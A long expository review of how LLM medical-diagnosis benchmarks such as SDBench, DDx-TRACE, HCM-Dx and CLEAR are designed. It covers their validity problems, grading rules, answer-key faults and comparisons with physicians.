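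Partial credit would not have eliminated the gap between scores on differentials and final diagnoses. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, gave ChatGPT a point for each correct decision on 36 vignettes from the same manual. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differentials and 76.9% on final diagnoses. The two studies, several generations of models apart, thus both found a gap of around 20 points with partial credit. This supports the critics' central point, because a test that asked only for the final diagnosis would have missed the lower score.

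Rao and colleagues' 2026 explanation is less secure. They argue that models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. But a model can fail the strict rule by listing too many conditions or too few, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The differential questions also come earliest, when the least information is available, so doctors might find them harder too. Rao and colleagues didn't test any doctors, and they state that the study wasn't designed for that comparison. The manual's list may also not be the only reasonable one, since experts can disagree about which conditions belong on an early differential.

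### Right answers from wrong evidence

A final diagnosis can also be correct for bad reasons. A model may have learned that a certain phrase often appears with a certain disease, and respond to the phrase while ignoring the findings that matter. It may give weight to an irrelevant detail that happens to favour the right answer, or make two mistakes that cancel out. These answers score the same as a well-reasoned one, but a model that relies on the phrase will probably go wrong with a patient whose record lacks it.

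Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, looked for such errors by taking cases apart. They split each case into separate findings, showed a model different combinations of them, and asked it to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. For each combination they recorded the margin, meaning how strongly the model preferred a given diagnosis to its closest rival. They then looked for findings that had an effect together beyond their separate effects. For two findings, A and B:

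interaction = margin with both − margin with A alone − margin with B alone + margin with neither

Suppose the margin for asthma is 1 with a cough alone, 1 with wheezing alone, 5 with both and 0 with neither. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so the two findings together raise the margin by 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. Such a positive interaction is often medically sound. A negative one can be too, because evidence for pneumonia should weaken the case for asthma. Liao and colleagues therefore asked five medically trained reviewers to judge 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus, a dataset that lists each patient's symptoms and history in separate fields.

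The reviewers accepted 111 of the 130 as clinically valid, called 8 questionable, and rejected 11 as invalid or shortcuts. In some of the rejected cases, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently made a model more confident of asthma or of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, details about the skin increased support for an inguinal hernia or influenza.

Only some of the suspicious patterns had much effect on the models' answers. Deleting a family history that mentioned myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, made one model much less confident of that diagnosis, though it still ranked it first. Another model switched to a different disease. Family history is legitimate evidence here, but the models seem to have given the name of the disease too much weight. In the hernia example, deleting the skin details made the model slightly more confident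 of the hernia and left its ranking unchanged, so the answer didn't depend on that odd evidence.

The audit shows that diagnostic accuracy can hide errors of this kind, but not that they are common. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious interactions in the review sample, so 11 out of 130 is not an error rate, and the main category of misuse made up only 1% to 3% of the total interaction strength in each model. All five models were small, with freely available weights. The team also ran the audit on 200 cases each from CUPCase and MedCaseReasoning and again found mostly plausible patterns, but the reviewers made detailed judgements only for DDXPlus.

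### How many of the clinicians' reasons models give

Wu and colleagues took a more direct approach and compared the models' written reasoning with the published reasoning in MedCaseReasoning. Their measure, reasoning recall, is the share of a case report's reasons that also appear in the model's reasoning, averaged over all the test cases. It resembles the recall score in CPC-Bench.

One report describes a patient with psychosis who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors gave three reasons for diagnosing schizophrenia: there was no sign of excess copper, the timing didn't fit a side effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and they found no drug use or other medical cause. A small Llama model mentioned only the first reason, so its recall was one out of three. It incorrectly diagnosed "post-liver-transplant psychosis".

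DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%. Wu and colleagues couldn't score o3, the most accurate model in their study, because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning. The models most often left out a rival diagnosis or a finding that counted against a common disease. A physician agreed with 84 of 89 decisions a language model made about which reasons matched.

Models with higher recall tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.71), so the final diagnosis carries some information about the reasoning, but it is far from a perfect guide. MedReason-8B, a version of the small Llama model with extra training on medical reasoning, gave the right diagnosis on the first attempt in 24.8% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the original. Its recall was lower, at 40.7% compared with 45.1%, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

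The measure has its own faults. Recall correlated even more strongly with the length of the reasoning (0.79) than with accuracy, and a model can raise its recall by listing more reasons, with no penalty for false or irrelevant ones. Doctors writing a case report may also leave out reasons that seem obvious to them. DeepSeek-R1's recall of 64% therefore means that it missed about a third of the reasons the doctors published, which doesn't show that a third of its reasoning was faulty.

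A reader also can't assume that a model's written explanation, however convincing, is how it reached its diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted steps from models' written reasoning on medical exam questions, one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. Some of the others may have contributed to the answer too, since another step could supply the same information once they were gone.

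### Claims about patient care

Some critics argue that no written test, however broad, can support a claim of clinical competence. In their view, only studies of models used in patient care can do that, because what matters is whether a model improves doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. Peter Attia MD compares models to medicines, which regulators don't approve just because early tests are promising. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia, whose commentary is covered in TUN's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn*, add that algorithms have made patients' outcomes worse when hospitals adopted them without enough testing. A model could name every disease in a set of CPCs and still harm patients, for example by prompting needless biopsies or leading a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis.

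This argument is right about claims of competence, but the tests are still useful. Alaa and colleagues severely criticize existing benchmarks but still defend benchmarking. They point out that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital, and that simulated patients are also constructed tests with their own validity problems. A written test can screen models before anyone risks a trial. A model that can't name the disease when a careful doctor has already gathered all the evidence is unlikely to name it with less. But a high score doesn't show that a model will do well with real patients, because it can fail with them in many other ways.

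Validity theory supports this reply. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another. There is good evidence for the narrow claim that o3, after reading a CPC's full presentation, usually includes the published diagnosis among its ten answers. The claim that o3 reasons like a specialist needs evidence about the other parts of a specialist's work. The same standard applies to the critics. Rao and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models aren't ready for unsupervised use with patients. Their results on 29 textbook vignettes are a fair reason for caution, but those results can't show how often a model would miss a dangerous condition in a clinic.

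Alaa and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of evidence without waiting for a trial of every model. A hospital would test models on both a public benchmark and its own patient records, measure how well the benchmark scores predict accuracy on the records, and publish only that result, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks and favour those whose scores predicted accuracy well in the most hospitals.

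## The case for rebuilding the test as a step-by-step encounter

Other researchers share many of these objections but think published cases can still support a better test. They would turn each case into a sequential test, in which the model starts with a few facts about the patient instead of the write-up and must ask for everything else, as a doctor does.

A team at Microsoft AI built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) on this principle. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues object that a model given the usual vignette never has to decide what to find out next or when it knows enough to stop. Its score can therefore hide familiar diagnostic mistakes, such as clinging to a first impression or ordering tests indiscriminately. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, made the same point to Reuters: "No patient ever came to see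 me with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

The idea is older than language models. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett described a program for sequential diagnosis in 1968, and later researchers built others for pathology and trauma care. These programs used probability theory to choose the next step. According to Nori and colleagues, they never spread widely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. INTERNIST-1 also prompted its user for more findings, though Miller and colleagues tested it on complete cases. A language model doesn't need experts to supply probabilities, and a second model can play the patient and the laboratory, so researchers can turn a published case into an encounter without writing a script for it.

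### How SDBench works

Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive NEJM cases published between 2017 and 2025 into step-by-step encounters. Each encounter opens with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics haven't helped.

From there, the model or doctor being tested can do only three things: ask about the history or examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis. They can ask questions and order tests as often as they like. They can give only one diagnosis, which ends the encounter, so a long list of possibilities gets no credit.

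A language model called the Gatekeeper answers the questions and returns the test results. In the 2025 preprint this was OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the full published case, including the diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It reports findings but doesn't interpret them, and it rejects vague requests, so a participant has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It withholds any scan until the participant orders it. If one finding would prove a particular disease, the participant must request the exact test that reveals it.

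No case report contains the result of every test that a doctor might reasonably order. In early trials, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a participant requested a result that wasn't in the report, and this gave clues. The published results mostly come from tests that the hospital's doctors chose, so participants could infer from a missing result that they were departing from those doctors' approach. A participant who suspected tuberculosis, for example, might drop the idea on learning that the report contained no test for it. The reply also penalized participants for pursuing sensible lines of inquiry that the hospital's doctors hadn't followed.

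Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without telling the participant it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussing them decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

SDBench also estimates what each encounter would cost. Without a price on tests, a participant could order all of them. A visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions, but it ends when the participant orders a test. A language model matches each test to a standard American billing code, and the price comes from a list that a large US health system published in 2023.

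Suppose a model asks ten questions, orders a $1,000 scan, asks two more questions, orders a $200 blood test and then gives its diagnosis. With these invented prices, the bill is:

$300 + $1,000 + $300 + $200 = $1,800

If the model had asked all twelve questions before the scan, it would have paid for only one visit and saved $300. The rule rewards thorough questioning before the first test, which is usually good practice. It also makes the thirtieth question free, although in a clinic that question would take up the doctor's and patient's time.

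When the participant gives a final diagnosis, another language model compares it with the reference diagnosis and accepts it if the two are close enough that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

### The diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft tested ordinary language models on SDBench, along with a system of its own, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). An orchestrator is a program that leads a language model through a set procedure. In this one, a single model plays five doctors who discuss the case:

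- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, with a probability for each.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

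The panel then agrees on one of the three permitted actions.

The first two roles rest on a simple piece of probability. Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely, and a test is positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. If the result is positive:

probability of A = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If two diseases are equally likely, a test that is positive in 90% of patients with either one leaves both at 50%. The test might be reasonable for someone with those symptoms, but it couldn't help distinguish between the two diseases. Nori and colleagues noticed that o3, working without the panel, often ordered such tests.

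The main example is a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal who became intoxicated after swallowing hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on the idea that an antibiotic had poisoned the patient. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the total cost was $3,431.

With the orchestrator, Dr. Hypothesis said in the first round that the timing meant the panel had to consider something toxic taken inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient, played by the Gatekeeper, admitted swallowing some. The panel then ordered a test for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone and confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795, including at least $300 for the visit, so the tests cost at most $495.

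This case is a good argument for the sequential format. The writer of an ordinary vignette would have to either mention the sanitiser, which makes the case easy, or omit it, which leaves the model little chance. In SDBench, any participant who thinks to ask can find out about it. However, the Gatekeeper always answers from the file, whereas a real patient who had been drinking sanitiser in secret might well deny it.

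DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a similar example from Microsoft's later study. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of causes. The orchestrator connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet containing little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. Because the developers selected both examples, the cases illustrate how the orchestrator can help but not how often it does.

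### Results on the 304 cases

The preprint gives accuracy and cost for several ways of working through the cases. All three orchestrator settings in the table run on o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
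| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the budget setting, the panel sees the estimated price of its tests and can cancel them. In the last setting, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their answers. The bill includes every test that any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once, and a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

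Newer results have replaced the orchestrator's 85.5% and the physicians' 20% that Microsoft publicized in 2025. The study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the orchestrator scored 83% on the 304 cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and online references. A cheaper setting of the orchestrator scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

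Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model, and with a strong model the orchestrator mainly saves money. In the preprint, the orchestrator without a budget raised o3's score by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, but cut its costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. The newer study seems to follow the same pattern. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

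A static test couldn't have measured those savings. The orchestrator with a budget and o3 by itself were almost equally accurate, but o3 spent more than three times as much, and in a hospital much of that difference would be extra scans and procedures. Nori and colleagues also found the opposite fault in weaker models, which considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

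### Whether the sequential version is harder

The available figures don't show scores falling when models have to find the evidence themselves, although the argument for withholding the write-up suggests they should. Given the full presentation, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of CPC-Bench cases. On SDBench, where it started with a few sentences and could give only one answer, it was right in 78.6% of cases.

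Doctors' scores don't drop either. On SDBench, doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% with it, compared with 16% and 24% respectively for the doctors McDuff and colleagues tested on the full case.

The doctors, cases and graders differed, and SDBench accepts answers with minor omissions, so these comparisons are too rough to establish that the sequential version is easier. But they don't support the assumption that it is harder.

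The case presentation in a clinicopathological conference (CPC) usually stops before the test that settles the diagnosis. In SDBench, a participant who suspects the right disease can order that test and read the result. The difficulty shifts from reaching a diagnosis on incomplete evidence to working out which evidence is missing. Doctors have to do both, and a model could be better at one than the other.

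To measure how much the full write-up helps, researchers would have to give the same model the same cases both as full write-ups and as step-by-step encounters, with the same grader. The preprint does not report this experiment, so its claim that static tests risk overstating models' competence remains a reasonable suspicion.

### The comparison with doctors

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians questioned the same Gatekeeper by text chat and made 764 diagnoses, completing 36 cases each on average. They spent about 12 minutes on a case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. The most accurate physician got 41% right, a lower score than GPT-4o's.

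The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the team had held back during development, whereas the orchestrator's main score covers all 304. This difference probably didn't put the physicians at a disadvantage, because the orchestrator running on o3 scored 83.9% on those 56 cases, slightly above its result on the full set. The physicians also made their requests one at a time, while the orchestrator could submit several together. When the team limited the orchestrator to one request at a time, its accuracy on the 56 cases did not change and its costs fell.

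A more serious problem was that the preprint's physicians couldn't look anything up. The team banned search engines because the published answers are online, but doctors at work consult references all the time. The *Science* study addressed this by adding physicians who had textbooks and online references. They scored 36%, which suggests that the ban had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, but they were still 47 points behind the orchestrator.

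The physicians also worked without help from colleagues. NEJM cases come from every branch of medicine, and nobody expects a family doctor to diagnose all of them alone. A family doctor who suspects a rare blood cancer would usually be right to refer the patient to a haematologist. SDBench doesn't allow referrals, so a doctor who can't name the disease gets the case wrong even if they would have made a good referral. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the proper comparison is with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

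They didn't test any teams. The hospital's doctors established a diagnosis in every published case, but that doesn't show how well a team would do, because the journal would be unlikely to publish a case the doctors had failed to diagnose. A fair comparison would need a group of specialists to work through the same encounters from the same opening sentences, with as much time as they wanted.

The results do support the narrower claim that, on rare and difficult cases from across medicine, the orchestrator is far more accurate than a generalist working alone for a few minutes with reference books. That could matter a great deal where a generalist is the only doctor available. According to Сизов, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". Showing that the system surpasses medicine as hospitals practise it would require the missing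 comparison with teams.

### What the reference diagnosis still controls

SDBench changes how a participant reaches the answer, but every case still has one reference diagnosis. That diagnosis is used to grade the answer, its only role in an ordinary test, but it can also affect the evidence because the Gatekeeper has access to it when inventing results.

In a transcript printed by Nori and colleagues, the patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The opening summary also mentions thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels, so the participant starts with a finding that other doctors had obtained from scans. After three rounds of questions, the orchestrator had three candidate diagnoses: IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in the organs; Erdheim-Chester disease, in which cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues;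 and lymphoma.

To check for IgG4-related disease, the panel ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. The panel noted that foamy histiocytes with a particular staining pattern would prove it, and that X-rays of the leg bones often show symmetrical hardening. It ordered a biopsy and the X-rays together, and both showed the expected findings.

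The printed transcript marks which results came from the published case and which the Gatekeeper made up, although participants never see these marks. The Gatekeeper made up the IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-rays. The orchestrator reasoned well and chose informative tests, but the results that turned it away from one disease and confirmed another came from a language model that had already been given the diagnosis.

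Inventing results removes the clue that "Not Available" would give, but the invented results may be clearer than real ones. Tests on real patients sometimes mislead; a biopsy, for example, can miss the diseased tissue. The Gatekeeper is supposed to return whatever the test would probably have found, so a participant who orders the right test is likely to get a clear confirmation. If a published diagnosis were wrong or incomplete, the invented results would still tend to support it. The physicians who reviewed the 508 responses looked for hints and for findings released too early, but that review can't show whether a real patient's results would have been as clear.

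The reference diagnosis also determines which parts of the encounter count. SDBench records every question and test, but its accuracy score depends only on the final answer, so it still doesn't grade treatment or the differentials, where Rao and colleagues found models weakest. Its cost estimate captures part of the process, including the price of a biopsy, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the biopsy's risk, the discomfort and the wait for results. A participant also cannot earn credit for deciding that a patient is healthy, because none of the 304 cases involves a healthy patient.

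Other interactive tests involve different compromises. Nori and colleagues describe MediQ, a 2024 benchmark that turns short questions in the style of the American licensing exam into conversations. The model can question the patient but can't order tests, so it covers less of the work-up than in SDBench. Google's researchers have separately assessed the quality of AMIE's conversations, including its empathy. SDBench doesn't measure this because its Gatekeeper supplies facts rather than playing a patient with feelings.

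Outside researchers can now experiment with SDBench. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, provides the code and the Gatekeeper's instructions, along with five invented cases that anyone can use. The NEJM cases require a licence from the journal, and a further set from hospital records requires training and a data agreement. With these materials, a researcher could hide the reference diagnosis from the Gatekeeper, have it invent missing results from the other findings alone, and measure how much the scores change.

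## Whether a case has one right answer

In most of these tests, a model scores only if it names the diagnosis the journal printed. Miller and colleagues let a case have several correct diagnoses when they tested INTERNIST-1, but most later tests allow only one. Critics say this rule marks some good answers as wrong. Their complaint covers four faults in the answer key, which need different remedies.

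### Four faults in an answer key

Koga, Martin and Dickson (2023) provide examples of all four in *Evaluating the performance of large language models*. They gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard written summaries of 25 patients from the Mayo Clinic's brain bank and asked what the pathologist had found in each brain.

**The evidence supports several diagnoses.** One patient, a 61-year-old man, often fell backwards and could barely move his eyes up or down, which suggests progressive supranuclear palsy. He was also incontinent, sometimes fainted and had a neck bent sharply forward, which suggests multiple system atrophy. His left hand had trouble with learned movements and his fingers jerked, which suggests corticobasal degeneration. The pathologist found corticobasal degeneration. GPT-4 had ranked it third, behind the other two, and the man's own doctors hadn't included it in their final diagnosis.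 Koga and colleagues call the models' lists reasonable, but GPT-4's answer is an error under top-1 accuracy.

A case can have more than one right answer when the patient has more than one disease. Two of the patients in Koga and colleagues' study had both corticobasal degeneration and Alzheimer's disease, but only corticobasal degeneration was accepted as correct. GPT-4 listed Alzheimer's first for both patients and got no credit for it. Accepting either disease would have raised its top-1 accuracy from 52% to 60%.

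**The label is more specific than the case description supports.** Another patient had globular glial tauopathy, a rare disease that pathologists recognise by how the protein tau collects in certain brain cells. Koga and colleagues say that even experts find it very hard to predict from the symptoms. GPT-4's first answer was primary progressive aphasia, a gradual loss of language, which describes the illness without identifying its cause. The patient's doctors had made the same diagnosis, along with a different tau disease.

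According to the medical reference service epocrates, giving credit for near misses raises o1-preview's score on the 143 CPCs from 78.3% to 97.9%, a difference of about 28 cases. Some of those answers may have been too vague and others wrong.

A published diagnosis can be doubtful or wrong. Doctors diagnosed one of the Mayo patients with corticobasal degeneration, but the pathologist found Alzheimer's disease. If the doctors had published the case while the patient was alive, a test built from it would have marked the right answer wrong. Doubtful cases also turn up in collections that physicians have checked. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test built from 211 published radiology cases, excluded 20 of them from its experiments because they were contradictory and even senior physicians disagreed about them.

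Researchers can fix three of these faults by adding the missing disease, accepting a broader name or discarding the case. Ambiguous evidence is harder to fix, because the answer key is already correct. The patient did have corticobasal degeneration, but a careful reader of the summary could still have thought another diagnosis more likely.

### What accuracy can't show

Suppose that of every 100 patients who match a vignette, 50 have disease A, 30 have B and 20 have C. One model gives exactly those probabilities, so it is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Another model gives A a probability of 100% for every patient. Both rank A first, so both have an expected top-1 accuracy of 50%.

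The multi-class Brier score distinguishes them. For each disease, the grader subtracts 1 from the model's stated probability if the patient has that disease, or 0 if not, and squares the result. The patient's score is the sum of these squares, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

| Patient's disease | Calibrated model | Model certain of A |
|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 | (1 − 1)² + 0² + 0² = 0 |
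| B (30%) | 0.5² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.78 | 1² + (0 − 1)² + 0² = 2 |
| C (20%) | 0.5² + 0.3² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.98 | 1² + 0² + (0 − 1)² = 2 |

Weighting each row by how common the disease is gives the expected scores:

calibrated model: 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.62

model certain of A: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.00

No other set of probabilities would score better than 0.62 on average here. The remaining error arises because the vignette doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. But on a single patient with disease A, the overconfident model does better, scoring 0 against the calibrated model's 0.38. The advantage of calibration therefore appears only over many cases.

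Top-k accuracy encourages long lists. In this example, a list containing only A is right half the time, a list of A and B is right 80% of the time, and a list of all three is always right. Adding seven far-fetched diseases to make a list of ten doesn't lower the score, so a model graded on top-10 accuracy should always fill all ten places. If it also gave each disease a probability of 10%, its Brier score would be 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, almost as bad as the score of the model that was certain of A.

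The Brier score still uses the one confirmed diagnosis, so a researcher who accepts that cases are ambiguous could keep the existing answer key and ask models for probabilities. But doctors often publish a case because the most likely disease turned out not to be the cause. If diagnosis A were correct in only 20 of 100 published cases like this one, the score would penalize a model calibrated to ordinary patients.

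### Answer keys with several diagnoses

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tests models without using confirmed diagnoses. Its test, HCM-Dx, uses 2,697 messages in which patients on an online consultation site asked what was wrong with them. A language model extracts the patient's basic details, symptoms and test results from each message. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus then propose diagnoses from that summary, and the answer key includes any diagnosis that at least two of them agree on.

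The key has three parts. The plausible set contains up to ten conditions that fit the message. Within it, the highly likely set contains the most probable conditions, and the safety-critical set contains severe ones that a doctor would need to consider or rule out. Li and colleagues then calculate:

plausibility = diagnoses on the model's list that are in the plausible set ÷ all diagnoses on its list

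coverage = diagnoses in the highly likely (or safety-critical) set that the model listed ÷ all diagnoses in that set

If a model lists five diagnoses and four are in the plausible set, its plausibility is 80%. If the safety-critical set contains two conditions and the model lists one of them, its safety-critical coverage is 50%. Listing more diagnoses might improve coverage, but every implausible addition lowers plausibility, whereas top-k accuracy doesn't penalize implausible additions.

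The five models that Li and colleagues tested mostly proposed plausible conditions, but their coverage of the highly likely and safety-critical conditions was much lower. When a language model rewrote the messages as neutral third-person case descriptions with the same medical content, the tested models gave shorter lists. Plausibility rose, while coverage of both likely and dangerous conditions fell. A single accuracy figure would have mixed these opposite changes. The doctors who originally answered the messages gave even shorter lists, usually committing to a few leading explanations, so a sensible doctor could score badly on coverage.

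Two clinicians checked the answer keys for 50 messages. They agreed that at least one condition was missing from 18% of the plausible sets and 20% of the safety-critical sets, but seldom agreed that a listed condition should be removed. The error rates were much higher if a change needed only one clinician's support, mainly because the two clinicians disagreed. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the messages, many of which contain too little information for a useful differential. They suggest that asking the patient a question might be a better response in those cases.

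This method also has a circularity problem. Four of the five tested models come from the same companies as the models that wrote the answer key, so a high score may partly reflect tendencies the models share. If the three models that wrote the key all left out a disease, a tested model would get no credit for naming it.

*DDx-TRACE* keeps the confirmed diagnosis and adds acceptable alternatives. Its cases come from EuroRad, a teaching collection run by the European Society of Radiology, and concern the brain and nervous system. The model starts with the patient's history and requests scans one at a time. After each step it gives four possible diagnoses, with probabilities that add up to 1. An LLM judge labels each diagnosis as an exact match, an acceptable alternative or unmatched, and the model's confidence score is:

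probability on the exact match + probability on acceptable alternatives − probability on unmatched diagnoses

The 13 models averaged −0.05 at the end of their cases, so on average they placed slightly more than half of their probability on diagnoses outside the key. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.53, which corresponds to about 77% on exact or acceptable diagnoses. But the formula doesn't reward calibration. If A, B and C from the earlier example were all in the key, the calibrated model and the model that put all of its probability on A would both get a perfect score of 1.

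*DDx-TRACE* offers some support for the single-label format. It grades each model's first diagnosis and its full list of diagnoses separately. Every model scored higher on the full list, but only two adjacent models in the ranking of 13 swapped places. The two scores aren't independent, since the first diagnosis is part of the list and the same judge grades both. Even so, the first diagnosis alone was enough to identify the top-scoring model.

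In the test, some models also named the right disease before the evidence they had seen ruled out others. An ordinary accuracy score would give them full credit. The best model reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis, with all the scans that physicians considered essential, in only 30.9% of cases.

### The problem of hindsight

The quality of an answer key with several diagnoses depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it, and that person or model has often read the end of the case. GPT-5.2 drafted the *DDx-TRACE* keys, and physicians with access to the final diagnosis corrected them. Once people know the answer, it tends to look more obvious than it was. For example, the Mayo patient had corticobasal degeneration, which anyone writing a differential from the pathologist's findings would include. His doctors didn't have those findings and settled on two other diseases.

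Hindsight can also make a writer leave out diseases that were reasonable at first but that later tests excluded. This matters most in a sequential test, because the reasonable diagnoses change as results come in. *DDx-TRACE* gives each diagnosis one label for the whole case, so a disease that was reasonable before the first scan can count as unmatched from the beginning.

The differential scores in *Beyond English benchmarks* are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a language model wrote the answer key from complete reports. The best models reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.20 to 0.27 out of 1. Such low scores could mean that the models reasoned poorly, or that they listed sensible possibilities that the model writing the key, with access to the outcome, had left out.

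Physicians who check single-label tests face the same problem. Wu and colleagues' reviewers judged that a reader could infer the reference diagnosis in 92% of cases, but they already knew that diagnosis. HCM-Dx avoids hindsight because the models that wrote its key were given only what the patient had written. The drawback is that nobody can check the key against what the patient turned out to have.

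### When the right answer is missing

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness of multiple-choice tests. These tests normally guarantee that one option is correct, so they never test whether a model notices when no option fits. Good diagnosticians need this skill because their first list of possibilities may not include the right disease.

The team altered questions from two exam collections and from the Clinical Challenges in the medical journal *JAMA*, which pair complicated real cases with questions about what to do next. For each question, they varied the number of wrong options, starting from one. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", which became the right answer.

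All 17 models did worse when they had to reject the wrong options than when they had to pick the correct one. On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. With the same cases and wrong options, it chose that option only 25% of the time when it was reworded as "I don't know", and 20% when it was reworded as "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues call the gap between picking right answers and rejecting wrong ones the "humility deficit", and found that it generally grew with model size.

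This is good evidence that a model can score high on multiple-choice questions and still be overconfident. It is weaker evidence on whether real cases have several right answers, because each altered question still had exactly one. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how close the wrong options were to the correct one, and the *JAMA* questions are about the next step in care rather than the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models.

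### Learning from experts who disagree

Another approach is to collect several experts' opinions and keep their disagreement in the answer key. Much of this work has used pictures of skin. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used photographs for which six dermatologists had each ranked the likely conditions. For one photograph, four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

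Earlier researchers turned such lists into a single label by giving each condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third. If tied conditions each get the full points for their position, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma gets 3.33. The answer key would then list only "haemangioma", and a system that answered "melanoma" would be marked wrong.

Stutz and colleagues instead treated the six lists as uncertain evidence of how likely each condition was. They used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists, and scored each AI system against all of them. For the photograph above, one system's three answers included haemangioma but not melanoma. The most probable condition was among those answers in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A system that listed both conditions scored 100% and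 99%.

In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition was significantly uncertain. A system's top-3 accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the draw, or about 78 of the 1,949 test cases reported in a companion paper, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). When the systems had to match the two or three leading conditions instead of just the first, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed. This conflicts with the stable ranking in *DDx-TRACE*, though Stutz and colleagues tested image classifiers rather than language models.

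The method's scores depend on an assumption about how far to trust the dermatologists. The method also makes it hard to tell whether experts disagree because some made careless mistakes or because the photograph lacks information. Using more or better-trained experts can reduce the mistakes, but it can't supply the missing information.

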